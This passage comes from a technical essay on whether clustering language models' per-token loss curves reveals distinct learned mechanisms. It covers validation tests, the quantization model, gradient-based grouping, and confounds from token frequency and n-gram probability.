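Benchmarks offer limited guidance on this choice. Holder and colleagues compared seven methods on 84 sets of labelled series using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the labels and about 0 for a match no better than chance. k-means scored 0.20 and k-Shape 0.24. The best method, a form of dynamic time warping, scored 0.30 but took over 17 hours per dataset. Dynamic time warping with ordinary averages as cluster centres did worst (0.19), because averaging point by point undoes the alignment. For this reason, *Lead-Lag Relationships in Financial Markets* pairs dynamic time warping with k-medoids, which uses an actual curve as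 each centre.

These rankings may not carry over to loss curves, since shifts in time are often irrelevant in the benchmark data. The low scores are more informative. Even the best method usually failed to recover known categories, so failing to find a mechanism by clustering is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

For most analyses, k-means on standardised losses is a sensible baseline because it is fast and easy to repeat. HDBSCAN better supports claims that particular groups exist, because it can leave tokens unassigned.

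### When there are no groups to find

The main danger is that k-means will return as many groups as the researcher requests, even though the heavy-tailed learning times that Wang and colleagues found may form a continuum.

Suppose learning times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between steps 1,000 and 100,000, and the tokens differ in nothing else. With four clusters, k-means on the logarithm of learning time puts the boundaries near steps 3,200, 10,000 and 32,000. With five, it puts them near steps 2,500, 6,300, 16,000 and 40,000. Tokens learned at steps 3,000 and 3,400 therefore fall in different clusters when there are four, but in the same cluster when there are five. In both cases, a plot of the average curves would show separate drops that could easily be mistaken for mechanisms forming one after another.

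Medical researchers have run into the same problem when grouping patients by how their health changes over time. *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?* (Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) simulated 500 people whose measurements followed a common upward trend, at levels spread evenly along a continuum. A popular method that chooses the number of groups by a statistical criterion found three groups in these data, and four in data without any pattern over time.

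The usual measures of quality did not reliably show that these groups were false. One common measure, the average probability with which the method assigns people to their groups, was above 0.8 for all three false groups in the continuum, where the customary threshold is 0.7. Two other measures did signal a problem, but they failed to do so in other simulations where the method also found the wrong groups. Each scenario used only one simulated dataset, so the study shows that such errors can happen but cannot estimate how often.

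A popular score for k-means has a similar weakness. The silhouette score compares each token's average distance to its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Silhouette values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters. An average above 0.5 can occur without distinct clusters, though people often take it as a sign of reasonable structure. For example, cutting a perfectly even continuum of learning times in half gives an average of 0.63.

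HDBSCAN is less likely to divide an even continuum into arbitrary clusters, because it separates groups at sparse regions and an even continuum has none. It can still report a hump in a smooth distribution as a cluster, and a learning-rate change could produce such a hump. It therefore helps to plot a histogram of learning times on a logarithmic scale before clustering. If the histogram has no dips, clusters that differ only in learning time are arbitrary.

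### Comparing the clusters with a simulated continuum

A more formal test is to simulate loss curves that have continuous timing and no groups, and run the whole analysis on them:

1. Fit a smooth distribution to the real learning times, without gaps or narrow peaks, and draw a new learning time for each simulated token.
2. Take the drop size, final loss and sharpness from a real token with a similar learning time.
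3. Compute the S-curve at the real checkpoints, and add the residuals (the differences between measured and fitted losses) of a randomly chosen real token.
4. Cluster the simulated curves with the same settings and record the silhouette or another score.
5. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated score is at least as high as the real one.

Using a token's whole row of residuals preserves slow fluctuations and any loss spikes that affect many tokens at once. If the residuals contain second drops that a real mechanism caused, the simulation will include some of that structure, making the test stricter than intended.

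*Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* offers a simpler procedure to follow. For each number of clusters from 2 to 10, it compares the silhouette score of the real data with those of 1,000 datasets simulated from a single bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data.

A normal distribution would be the wrong comparison for loss curves because it fills a rounded cloud, while S-curves with continuously varying learning times lie along a bent line in the space of possible curves. The real data could easily score higher than data simulated from a normal distribution without containing any clusters. The simulation has to include everything we already believe about the curves except the groups.

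### Resampling, repeat runs and outliers

Another common test is to repeat the clustering with some of the data left out and check whether the clusters stay the same. *Integrated multi-omic and symptom clustering reveals lower-gastrointestinal disorders of gut-brain interaction heterogeneity* does this on 1,000 random subsets, each containing 75% of the patients. For every pair of patients, it computes the fraction of subsets containing both in which they fall in the same cluster. A cluster counts as stable if the average of this fraction over its pairs is significantly above 0.5. With loss curves, the subsets should leave out whole text sequences instead of single tokens.

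A clustering needs to be stable, but stability is weak evidence that the clusters are real. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) applied a widely used stability method to simulated data with no clusters. The stability score kept improving as they requested more clusters, so the method selected ten, the largest number they tried. When they instead compared stability scores with those from simulated data, two of seven published medical datasets showed no significant evidence of clusters, although the original studies had each reported seven clusters.

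A very large sample makes the problem worse. If a million tokens lie on a smooth continuum, leaving out a quarter of them barely moves the k-means boundaries. Nearly every pair of tokens will be either always in the same cluster or always in different ones, so the clusters will look extremely stable.

Agreement between runs is more demanding. One clusters the same tokens separately in two runs and compares the results with the adjusted Rand index, which also works for comparing two clusterings. It starts from the share of token pairs that both clusterings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both, and corrects for chance:

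adjusted Rand index = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The groupings of the four tokens by timing and by size agree on only two of the six pairs. Their adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which is worse than the 0 expected by chance.

A high index still doesn't rule out a continuum, because learning times are fairly reproducible. If we cut the evenly spread learning times from before into four clusters, and each token's learning time in the second run is within 26% of its value in the first, only about 7.5% of tokens change cluster and the index is about 0.81. The simulated continuum should therefore also have two runs, with the differences in learning time between them taken from the real runs. The real clusters are interesting if they agree clearly better across runs than the simulated ones do.

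A change in timing between runs is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if the whole cluster shifts together. If a mechanism forms at step 5,000 in one run and step 6,000 in another, the losses of all the tokens that depend on it should drop about 1,000 steps later in the second run. Independent variation in single tokens would not produce this shared delay.

With HDBSCAN, one should also report the share of tokens left as outliers. If there are five clean clusters but 70% of tokens are unassigned, the clusters describe only a minority of the data. Removing outliers can also inflate the other scores. Two runs will agree better if one compares only the tokens that both assigned to a cluster, and Kangaslahti and colleagues leave outliers out when they compute what share of the carrying digits a cluster captures. It's fairest to report results with and without outliers, for several settings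 of *m*.

### Useful clusters that need not match mechanisms

Clusters can be useful even if they are arbitrary. In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) used them to choose data for fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular task. They fine-tuned a small, 70-million-parameter model on about 262,000 mathematics problems and recorded the loss on each complete answer rather than on each token. They grouped the loss curves into 100 clusters and picked about the same number of problems from each.

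A larger model with 410 million parameters did better when trained on 30,000 of these problems than on the full set, for the same number of training steps. Training on 30,000 randomly selected problems did not beat the full set. The loss curves therefore contain useful information that carries over from a small model to a larger one.

Yang and colleagues argue that the clusters correspond to knowledge or skills. Problems in the same cluster were often of the same type, such as open-ended algebra or multiple-choice questions, and most clusters consisted largely of a single topic. But answer format could explain part of this, since a short program and a multiple-choice letter are likely to have different losses whatever skill they require. Yang and colleagues also clustered each source of problems separately, which by itself makes the clusters more uniform.

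One proof shows that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients, meaning they push the model's weights in similar directions. The proof relies on several assumptions, and its upper bound on the difference between gradients stays above zero even for identical curves, so it doesn't establish that two examples with the same curve use the same mechanism.

The method also worked about equally well with different numbers of clusters, which suggests that its success depends mainly on a varied selection rather than on finding one correct set of skills. Picking equally from every cluster gives more weight to unusual loss curves, and would do so even if the clusters were 100 arbitrary pieces of a continuum.

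## When a shared curve implies a shared mechanism

Suppose the losses on several thousand tokens all drop between steps 4,000 and 5,000. The argument that one mechanism predicts them all assumes that a mechanism forms within a short stretch of training, that its formation lowers the loss on the tokens that need it, and that nothing else changes the loss on those tokens at that time. If all three assumptions hold, the losses on tokens that share a mechanism will drop at the same time.

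A researcher who clusters loss curves has to reverse this argument and infer a shared mechanism from a shared drop in loss. That conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the losses on other tokens may drop during the same part of training for unrelated reasons.

Coincidental drops in loss matter more when many tokens don't depend on the mechanism. Suppose 10,000 of a million tokens depend on a mechanism, and the loss on 9,000 of them drops between two neighbouring checkpoints. If the loss on 5% of the other 990,000 tokens also happens to drop there, that adds 49,500 tokens, and only 15% of the tokens with a drop depend on the mechanism. If only 0.5% of the others drop, the share rises to 65%. A shared drop is therefore much better evidence of a shared mechanism when few other losses are dropping.

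### The quantization model

The theory that comes closest to justifying the reverse step is the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. They proposed it to explain why the average loss follows a power law as models grow, and it makes three assumptions:

- What a model learns consists of discrete skills, called quanta. The model either has a skill or lacks it.
- Models learn the skills in order of how often text requires them.
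- The frequencies follow a power law, so that the *k*-th most used skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)).

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss by a fixed amount. After the model has learned *n* skills, the share of tokens whose skill it still lacks and the loss that remains to be removed are both roughly proportional to *n*^(−*α*).

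Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. For monogenic tokens, a shared loss curve almost implies a shared skill. If the model learns one skill at a time, two such tokens whose losses drop at exactly the same moment must depend on the same skill.

Real checkpoints are too far apart to separate skills by when they are learned, except for the most common ones. If the quantization model is extended to training time in the simplest way, the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the *k*-th most common skill takes *k*^(*α*+1) times as long as the first. Michaud and colleagues' measurements on the Pythia models suggest an *α* of about 0.083. The 10th and 11th skills would then differ in learning time by 11%, but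 the 1,000th and 1,001st by only 0.1%. With checkpoints 2.5% apart, as in the later part of Chang and colleagues' schedule, about 23 skills near rank 1,000 would form between consecutive checkpoints. So even if the theory were exactly right, a cluster of rare monogenic tokens would usually mix many skills of similar frequency.

The theory is also less secure when extended to training time. Michaud and colleagues tested this extension on 500 parity tasks, the odd-or-even problems that Minniti and colleagues also used. The loss on each task again dropped at its own time, but the number of steps needed to learn a task was proportional to its frequency to the power of −0.81 instead of the predicted −1, so the network learned rare tasks sooner than expected. The average loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory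 usually makes good predictions for model size but gives too low an exponent for training steps.

In the Pythia models, the error is in the opposite direction. The theory implies an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. Small models may run out of capacity before they run out of training steps, which would slow the decline in loss late in training. Even if that explains the gap, the timing of skills in real language models doesn't follow the simple formula.

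### Most tokens improve at several model sizes

Michaud and colleagues studied about 10 million tokens in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, while the loss on others drops abruptly at one. If the theory is right, most tokens are therefore polygenic, meaning that predicting them draws on several skills. The simple version of the theory, in which each token has one skill and one drop, covers only a minority.

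This doesn't show that most curves over training time have several drops, because the loss on a token could drop once in every run and still end up lower in each larger model.

The abrupt cases are weak evidence for discrete skills, because each model size had only one run. Michaud and colleagues themselves point out that a sharp drop could be noise. Among 10 million tokens, a coincidence that affects one in 100,000 would still produce 100 convincing plots. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several seeds at each size and checking whether the average over seeds declines smoothly. The PolyPythias runs that van der Wal and colleagues later released make this possible for models up to 410 million parameters. Since the threshold might shift between seeds, it would be best to look at each run as well as the average.

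Michaud and colleagues also concede that discreteness is their riskiest assumption. Gradual improvement is common, and a smooth process might explain it more simply than many small hidden jumps. A difference between the parity tasks and the Pythia models also suggests a smooth process. The losses on the parity tasks form two separate groups, for tasks the network has and hasn't learned, while the losses of the Pythia models show no such division.

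### Tokens that need several skills

Suppose a token needs one skill that the model learns at step 1,000 and another that it learns at step 5,000. There are two simple rules for the shape of its loss curve.

Wang and colleagues assume that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every regularity needed to predict it:

learning time of a token = the latest learning time among the regularities it needs

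Under this latest-prerequisite rule, the token's learning time is step 5,000, and its loss does not change at step 1,000. Under an additive rule, each skill lowers the loss separately. Michaud and colleagues assume the additive rule when they explain tokens that improve at several model sizes. The table shows the loss under both rules for a token that falls from 10 bits to 2, and for two tokens that each need only one of the skills.

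| Training step | Early skill only | Late skill only | Both, latest-prerequisite rule | Both, additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the latest-prerequisite rule holds, a token that needs both an early and a late skill joins the cluster of tokens that need only the late one. These tokens do all need the late skill, but the loss curve doesn't show that this token also needs the early one.

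If the additive rule holds, the token's cluster depends on which skill lowers its loss more. In the table, its curve has a correlation of 0.89 with the late token and 0.80 with the early one, so an algorithm that uses correlation would probably place it with the late tokens. If the early skill removed 6 of the 8 bits instead of 4, the correlations would be 0.71 with the late token and 0.95 with the early one, and the token would move to the early cluster, although it needs both skills in either case.

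Which rule applies depends on whether one skill is useful without the other. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes a task in which some answers are the parity of six bits, combined from two sets of three. A network that has learned the parity of only one set still has a 50% chance of answering correctly and a loss of 1 bit, so the latest-prerequisite rule is exact here.

Minniti and colleagues built tasks in which one skill helps even without the other. Each of the 32 tasks combined a private parity with one shared by all the tasks, and the answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. The loss on one task dropped to a plateau near half a bit when the network learned the private parity, and to zero when it learned the shared one.

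That staircase is an average over many inputs, and the loss curves for single inputs look quite different. The expected losses are easy to calculate for a network whose probabilities match what it has learned at each stage.

| Private parity | Shared parity | Answer | Share of inputs | Loss before either skill | After the private parity | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
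| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0 |

For half the inputs, a private parity of 0 determines the answer, so the loss drops once and then stays flat. For a quarter, the loss falls in two steps. For the remaining quarter, it rises from 0.42 bits to 1 bit before it falls, because the network first assigns a higher probability to the answer 1, then assigns both answers equal probability. The same two skills produce three kinds of curve, so a clustering algorithm could split the inputs of one task into three clusters.

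Ordinary text probably follows the additive rule more often, because partial knowledge usually narrows the options. After "The capital of France is", a model that has learned only that a city name comes next might narrow 50,000 candidates to 1,000, which lowers the loss from 15.6 bits to about 10. Learning the fact about France can later remove most of the remaining loss. However, the effect of one skill can depend on another. A skill may lower the loss by 5 bits in a model that has a second skill and have no effect in a model that doesn't. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization hypothesis for typically treating skills as independent contributions and leaving their dependencies largely unexplored.

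Wang and colleagues assume the latest-prerequisite rule, and their results don't show that it holds for text. They fit a single drop to each curve, which would miss a smaller drop elsewhere in it. Their synthetic data also suits the rule, because each problem is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, and a model that can't do one of the additions is left with 23 equally likely answers.

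A single cluster label doesn't suit polygenic tokens, so Kangaslahti and colleagues split each token's loss into parts before clustering.

### How the inference fails

Two mechanisms can form at the same time. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to write numerals out in English (346 becomes "three hundred forty six") and used its gradients to divide what it learned into 13 candidate components. Three of these had almost completely formed by the first checkpoint saved after training began, and the rest formed at different times between about steps 250 and 1,500. Tokens that depended on any of the three early components would have had nearly the same loss curve.

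Denser checkpoints might have separated those three, but some mechanisms may form together. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. They tested whether simple classifiers could read the intermediate results of a standard algorithm from the models' internal activity. Some pairs of intermediate results became readable at the same time, even though the algorithm needs one to compute the other.

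A researcher could test whether a cluster contains two mechanisms by changing the training data. Suppose the cluster contains tokens from recipes and tokens from computer code, and the researcher trains a new model on half as much code. If the two kinds of token depend on different mechanisms, the loss on code tokens should drop later, while the loss on recipe tokens should drop at about the same time as before. If they share a mechanism, both drops should shift together, since there are fewer examples overall to train it. Minniti and colleagues showed that frequency can change the order in which a network learns computations. In tasks where one computation could build on a simpler one, the network learned the simpler one first when the two were about equally common. When the more complex one was five times as common, the network usually learned that first. The drawback of this test is that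 each such question requires a second training run.

Conversely, tokens that rely on the same mechanism can have different loss curves because they also need other things. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the same three operations solve expressions of ten different lengths, but an 8-layer transformer learned the shortest first and the longest last over 400,000 steps. Clustering the answers by loss curve would group them by length, and someone might report up to ten mechanisms for what is largely the same arithmetic. The clusters would reflect a real difference, since the model has to carry intermediate results through more operations in longer expressions, but they would hide the arithmetic that all the expressions share.

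A mechanism can also form without immediately lowering any loss. If an attention head already predicts a set of tokens almost perfectly, a second head that learns to do the same thing can barely lower their loss. A mechanism may also be useless until another one exists, as with the two sets of bits in the six-bit parity. Naidu and colleagues found that models compute the carry in binary addition before the loss changes. A drop in loss therefore gives the latest time by which a mechanism began to help, but the mechanism may have formed much earlier. Someone who compares the checkpoints before and after the drop could find it fully formed in both.

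Finally, Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Tokens that depend on such a skill would have loss curves with long, gentle slopes, similar to those of many unrelated tokens.

Mechanisms that form at the same time produce clusters that are too broad, while extra prerequisites produce clusters that are too narrow. A researcher can often fix the second error by reading the tokens, because two clusters of arithmetic answers, for example, look alike. A cluster that merges two mechanisms is harder to recognise, since people are good at finding something that any two groups of tokens have in common.

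### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues' other method compares tokens by their gradients (one number for each weight) at a single checkpoint, so it doesn't use timing. Two tokens' gradients should point in similar directions if the model uses the same weights in the same way to predict both, and should be nearly perpendicular if it uses different parts of the network.

A small calculation shows why this can separate tokens that a loss curve can't. In one small training step, the loss on a token falls by approximately

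learning rate × (the token's gradient · the average gradient)

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take a network with two weights and two kinds of token, equally common, with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). The average gradient is (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on both kinds falls by 0.2, so their curves drop together. Yet their gradients are perpendicular, because each kind depends on a different weight. To drop at the same time, two losses only need gradients that agree with the average, and they can do that without agreeing with each other.

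The method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each token, using only the weights in the attention layers and the layers between them, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the angle between every pair of gradients, and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1.
3. Group the tokens by spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and looks for sets of tokens with strong links to each other.

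Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters excluding embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%. They reasoned that there is no mechanism to find where a model predicts badly, and that very easy tokens are more likely to be monogenic. They asked for 400 clusters, an average of 25 tokens each.

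Many, but not all, clusters showed a coherent pattern. In most of these, the correct token was always the same, usually for a recognisable reason. A few, such as those containing increasing number sequences, followed a more abstract rule. The method gave similar results on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained the comma after an opening phrase like "A few moments later", and a third contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

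Choosing very easy tokens also rules out an explanation that most analyses of loss curves leave open, which is that the clusters differ in final loss. All 10,000 tokens have a final loss below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), so differences in final loss can't explain the clusters.

The many clusters in which every correct token is the same are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through the network from the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct token. Two occurrences of the same correct token therefore start with a similar signal, even if the model predicts them in different ways. The number sequences are better evidence because their correct tokens differ.

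Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on their parity tasks, where they knew the true groups. Gradients from the same task were more similar on average than gradients from different tasks. But the cluster sizes fell with rank to the power of about −1.1, while the known task frequencies implied an exponent of −1.4. In the language model, the measured exponent was −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. Since Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, this agreement provides little support for the theory.

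In early experiments, the method also failed to group tokens that the model could predict by copying, which is the best-known mechanism. Michaud and colleagues therefore removed any token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the passage. Clustering by loss curve is most likely to work on tokens of this kind, because of the induction bump.

Computing time is another limitation. Comparing 10,000 tokens took a few hours on a large GPU. Comparing a million would take years on the same machine, because there are 10,000 times as many pairs. Michaud and colleagues describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable, and later work has moved towards taking apart the weights directly. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, decomposed the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model and recovered small subnetworks responsible for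 specific behaviours.

Gradients are probably most useful as a second step, after clustering tokens by loss curve. A cluster of a few thousand tokens is small enough to compare gradients pairwise, and if they fall into two clearly separate groups, the cluster has probably merged two mechanisms. It makes sense to compute the gradients at a checkpoint in the middle of the drop in loss, because the gradient of a well-predicted token is tiny and noise can easily change its direction. The comparison should also focus on pairs with different correct tokens, so that the two groups don't simply reflect two common words.

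## Checking whether the clusters only reflect frequency and difficulty

Comparing gradients can reveal that a cluster mixes two mechanisms. But a cluster may also reflect no mechanism at all, because its tokens are grouped only by being about equally common or equally easy to predict. Simple statistics of the text explain some features of a loss curve very well and others poorly, so this is a greater concern when the features that distinguish the cluster are ones these statistics explain well.

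### How well simple statistics explain the shape of a curve

Chang and colleagues tried to predict five measures of each token's loss curve from the text alone. They averaged each measure over the five runs and fitted linear regressions to all one million tokens. The first two predictors were the logarithm of the token's frequency and its 5-gram probability (its probability given the previous four tokens). They then added four more: the number of tokens in the context, how common those tokens are, how varied the token's usual surroundings are, and its part of speech (including whether it is a whole word or a piece of one).

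| Curve measure | Explained by frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | Added by the other four | Total | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 2.0% | 61.2% | over 99% |
| Variability late in training | 24.8% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 31.5% | 90% |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 78.1% | 96% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% | 4.1% | 27.2% | 95% |
| Variability between runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 28.1% | – |

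The ceiling is an estimate of how much of the variation is the same in every run, and so could in principle be explained by the text. It equals 5*r*/(1 + 4*r*), a standard formula for the average of five runs, where *r* is the average correlation between single runs.

Age of acquisition comes closest to simply measuring frequency, partly because of the halfway mark in its definition. Still, every occurrence of a word has the same frequency, so differences between occurrences of the same word can account for at most 24% of the variation in age of acquisition. If two clusters differ mainly in when the loss drops, frequency is the first explanation to check.

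By contrast, the six predictors explain only 27% of the variation in forgettability (how much a token's loss rises), although about 95% of it is reproducible. Roughly two thirds of the variation therefore recurs from run to run for reasons the predictors don't capture, so clusters that differ in forgettability could reflect much more than what these predictors measure.

The part that the six predictors leave unexplained need not reflect a mechanism. A token may be hard to predict because of a detail ten words back, which a 5-gram probability misses. None of the predictors records whether the token has already appeared in the passage, so any effect of induction heads would mostly end up in the unexplained part. Allowing the continuous predictors to interact raised the explained share by less than three percentage points, so the gap is more likely due to missing predictors than to interactions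 between the existing ones.

Frequency can also make tokens' losses rise together when the tokens share no mechanism. Weight decay, a standard training technique, shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that this disproportionately harms rare tokens, and that the average loss doesn't show it. A cluster of rare tokens with slowly rising losses might therefore reflect only the effect of weight decay.

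The order in which Chang and colleagues added the predictors matters too. Frequent tokens tend to have high 5-gram probabilities (the correlation is 0.632), and frequency came first, so it gets the credit for everything the two share. The published figures are enough to work out what would happen in the opposite order. For final surprisal, 5-gram probability alone would explain

(0.632 × √0.268 + 0.775 × √0.325)² = 0.59

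where 0.775 is √(1 − 0.632²). Frequency would then add only about 0.2 percentage points. For forgettability, 5-gram probability alone would explain about 23%, and frequency would again add almost nothing. For age of acquisition, 5-gram probability alone would explain only about 28%, and frequency would add nearly 49 points.

Matching tokens on frequency is a sensible first check for clusters that differ in timing. For clusters that differ in final loss or in how their loss rises, matching on n-gram probability is much more important.

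### How well simple statistics explain a single checkpoint

Michaelov and colleagues report an even larger figure, but it measures something different. They predicted the log-probability that a model assigns to each word at a single checkpoint, and did this for 1,418 checkpoints and more than 110,000 words in context. Their three predictors were the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They measured similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together.

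Early in training, when the models rely most on frequency, these three statistics explain between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share then falls sharply and levels off in models with fewer than about 0.5 billion parameters. It falls furthest in the largest models, where it is still at least 50% at the end of training.

The early peak is expected, because a model that has learned little besides word frequencies will assign probabilities that word frequencies explain. This matters for clustering because the first part of every loss curve is then almost a function of frequency. An easy check is to leave out the early columns of the loss matrix and cluster again. In Chang and colleagues' schedule, about 22 of the 222 checkpoints come before step 3,000. If the clusters change completely without these columns, the original clusters were probably frequency bands.

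The 50% figure for the end of training is weak evidence about the shape of the curves. Suppose two words have the same frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity to their context, and both end training with a loss of 3 bits, but the loss dropped at step 5,000 for one and at step 50,000 for the other. A regression at the last checkpoint could predict both losses perfectly without capturing this difference in timing, which would lead a clustering algorithm to put the words in different groups. Chang and colleagues' regressions address timing and rises in loss directly, so they are a better guide to what clusters might contain.

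The 50% figure may also be too high for longer texts. Michaelov and colleagues used single sentences, which give a model few chances to copy earlier text. Simple statistics would probably explain less in a passage where copying helps.

Frequency still had some influence late in training, when the models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would justify. Two tokens that a model predicts by the same mechanism can therefore differ in loss because one is more common.

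### Which tokens a model learns late

Wang and colleagues compared the average learning times of different kinds of token in real text. Their fitted learning times don't depend on a halfway mark, yet common tokens still come first and rare ones much later. So the link between frequency and timing isn't just an artefact of how Chang and colleagues defined age of acquisition.

Learning time also varies by domain. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages came first, then mathematics and factual knowledge, then reasoning and question answering, and finally code. Chinese tokens came slightly later than English ones, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to how the tokenizer splits Chinese or to the balance of languages in the training text.

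The third factor was how much context a token needs. Wang and colleagues measured this as the shortest context with which the model reached 90% of its full-context performance on that token. Average learning time rose steadily with this length and was longest for tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context.

These results are averages for whole groups, and Wang and colleagues looked at each factor separately. Models may learn code late because its tokens are rare, because they need long contexts, or for some reason specific to code. The averages also don't show how much learning times vary within a group. The results are a good reason to record all three factors, but they can't show which one produced a particular cluster.

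In Chang and colleagues' regressions, the number of preceding tokens added less than one percentage point for every measure. But controlling for a token's position in the text can't replace measuring how much context is needed to predict it, because a token with 100 tokens before it may be predictable from only the last two.

### What happens when the frequencies change

Wang and colleagues also changed how often a model saw certain examples, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They first measured when a reference model learned each of their synthetic arithmetic problems, and divided the problems into 100 intervals by learning time. Then they resumed training from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 for 10,000 steps each, moving ten percentage points of the training mixture from problems learned very early to problems from a single interval.

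The extra examples helped most when the model was about to learn them anyway. When training restarted from step 100,000, the best examples came from intervals 25 to 30. The best intervals were 50 to 60 from step 200,000 and 70 to 90 from step 300,000. With extra examples that it would normally learn just after the restart, the model reached a set target 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast as with the original mixture, mostly because the loss dropped earlier rather than more steeply.

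Extra examples from distant intervals made little difference within the 10,000 steps. In a related test, Wang and colleagues assigned wrong answers to problems that the reference model never learned, which barely changed the results. More examples can therefore make the loss drop earlier, but apparently only once the model has learned enough to use them.

Frequency can't fully explain the order of learning either. The model learned short problems before long ones even when all ten lengths were equally common, so difficulty must have had its own effect.

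This experiment also separates the frequency of a token from the frequency of a kind of problem. The answers to hard and easy problems come from the same 23 tokens, so the frequency of the answer token can't explain much of the difference in learning time. The experiment changed how often a kind of problem appeared. In ordinary text, the corresponding quantity would be how often situations that require a certain mechanism occur, and controlling for word frequency doesn't control for that.

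A test on real text gave a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and gave more weight to passages with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster, but this loss is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens the model learned earlier.

### Why agreement between runs does not settle the matter

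A token's loss curve is very similar from one run to the next. Chang and colleagues compared each token's curve in one run with every token's curve in another. For the median token, its own curve in the second run was closer than those of 99.93% of the other tokens. This reproducibility alone doesn't show that the clusters reflect more than frequency and difficulty.

But a word's frequency is the same in every run. Suppose a loss curve depends only on frequency, apart from random noise in each run, and a word makes up one token in 1,000, so a sample of a million tokens contains about 1,000 occurrences of it. If we compare one occurrence's curve from the first run with all the curves from the second, about 500 of the other occurrences' curves would by chance be closer to it than its own second curve. As long as the curves of all other words were further away, its own second curve would still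 be closer than 99.95% of the million. A figure like 99.93% can therefore arise even if only frequency shapes the curves.

Real curves depend on more than frequency, but a token's n-gram probability, its part of speech and the ambiguity of its sentence are also the same in every run. Agreement between runs shows that something about the text determines the curve, and it could be any of these properties.

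Chang and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, which seems right. Their runs used the training text in different orders, so a sudden change at the same point in every run can't come from a particular batch. It must reflect some state that the models reach. That state could be the formation of a new mechanism, or it could simply be that the model has been trained on enough examples of a rare word.

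A more informative comparison would rank a token's own curve only against the curves of closely matched tokens, ideally other occurrences of the same word with a similar 5-gram probability. If the matched statistics determined the curve apart from noise, the token's own curve would on average be closer than half of the others. If it were closer than 95% of them, something else about the token's context would have to affect the curve's shape.

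Agreement between runs also depends on frequency. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predicted probabilities differ between models trained from different seeds. Frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", converged faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. Chang and colleagues' runs were most alike at almost exactly the point in training where their predictions matched overall token frequencies. A cluster of common words will therefore tend to recur in a second run whether or not it is related to a mechanism, so it is fairer to compare agreement between clusters of similar frequency.

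Disagreement between training runs can also mislead. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models from different seeds first become more alike, then diverge sharply, then slowly become more alike again, though the smaller models never completed that last stage. If a late cluster in a small model fails to appear in a second run, this general divergence may be the reason.

### A procedure for checking clusters

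A researcher can test directly whether the clusters contain more than simple statistics:

1. For each token, record its frequency, its n-gram probabilities, its position in the text and the length of context it needs.
2. Try to predict each token's cluster from these measures, using different text sequences for fitting and testing.
3. Compare tokens with similar values of the measures, and cluster again within these matched groups. Alternatively, subtract the part of each loss curve that the measures predict and cluster what is left.
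4. Check whether the clusters still predict something that neither the loss curves nor the measures contain directly, such as whether the token repeats earlier text.

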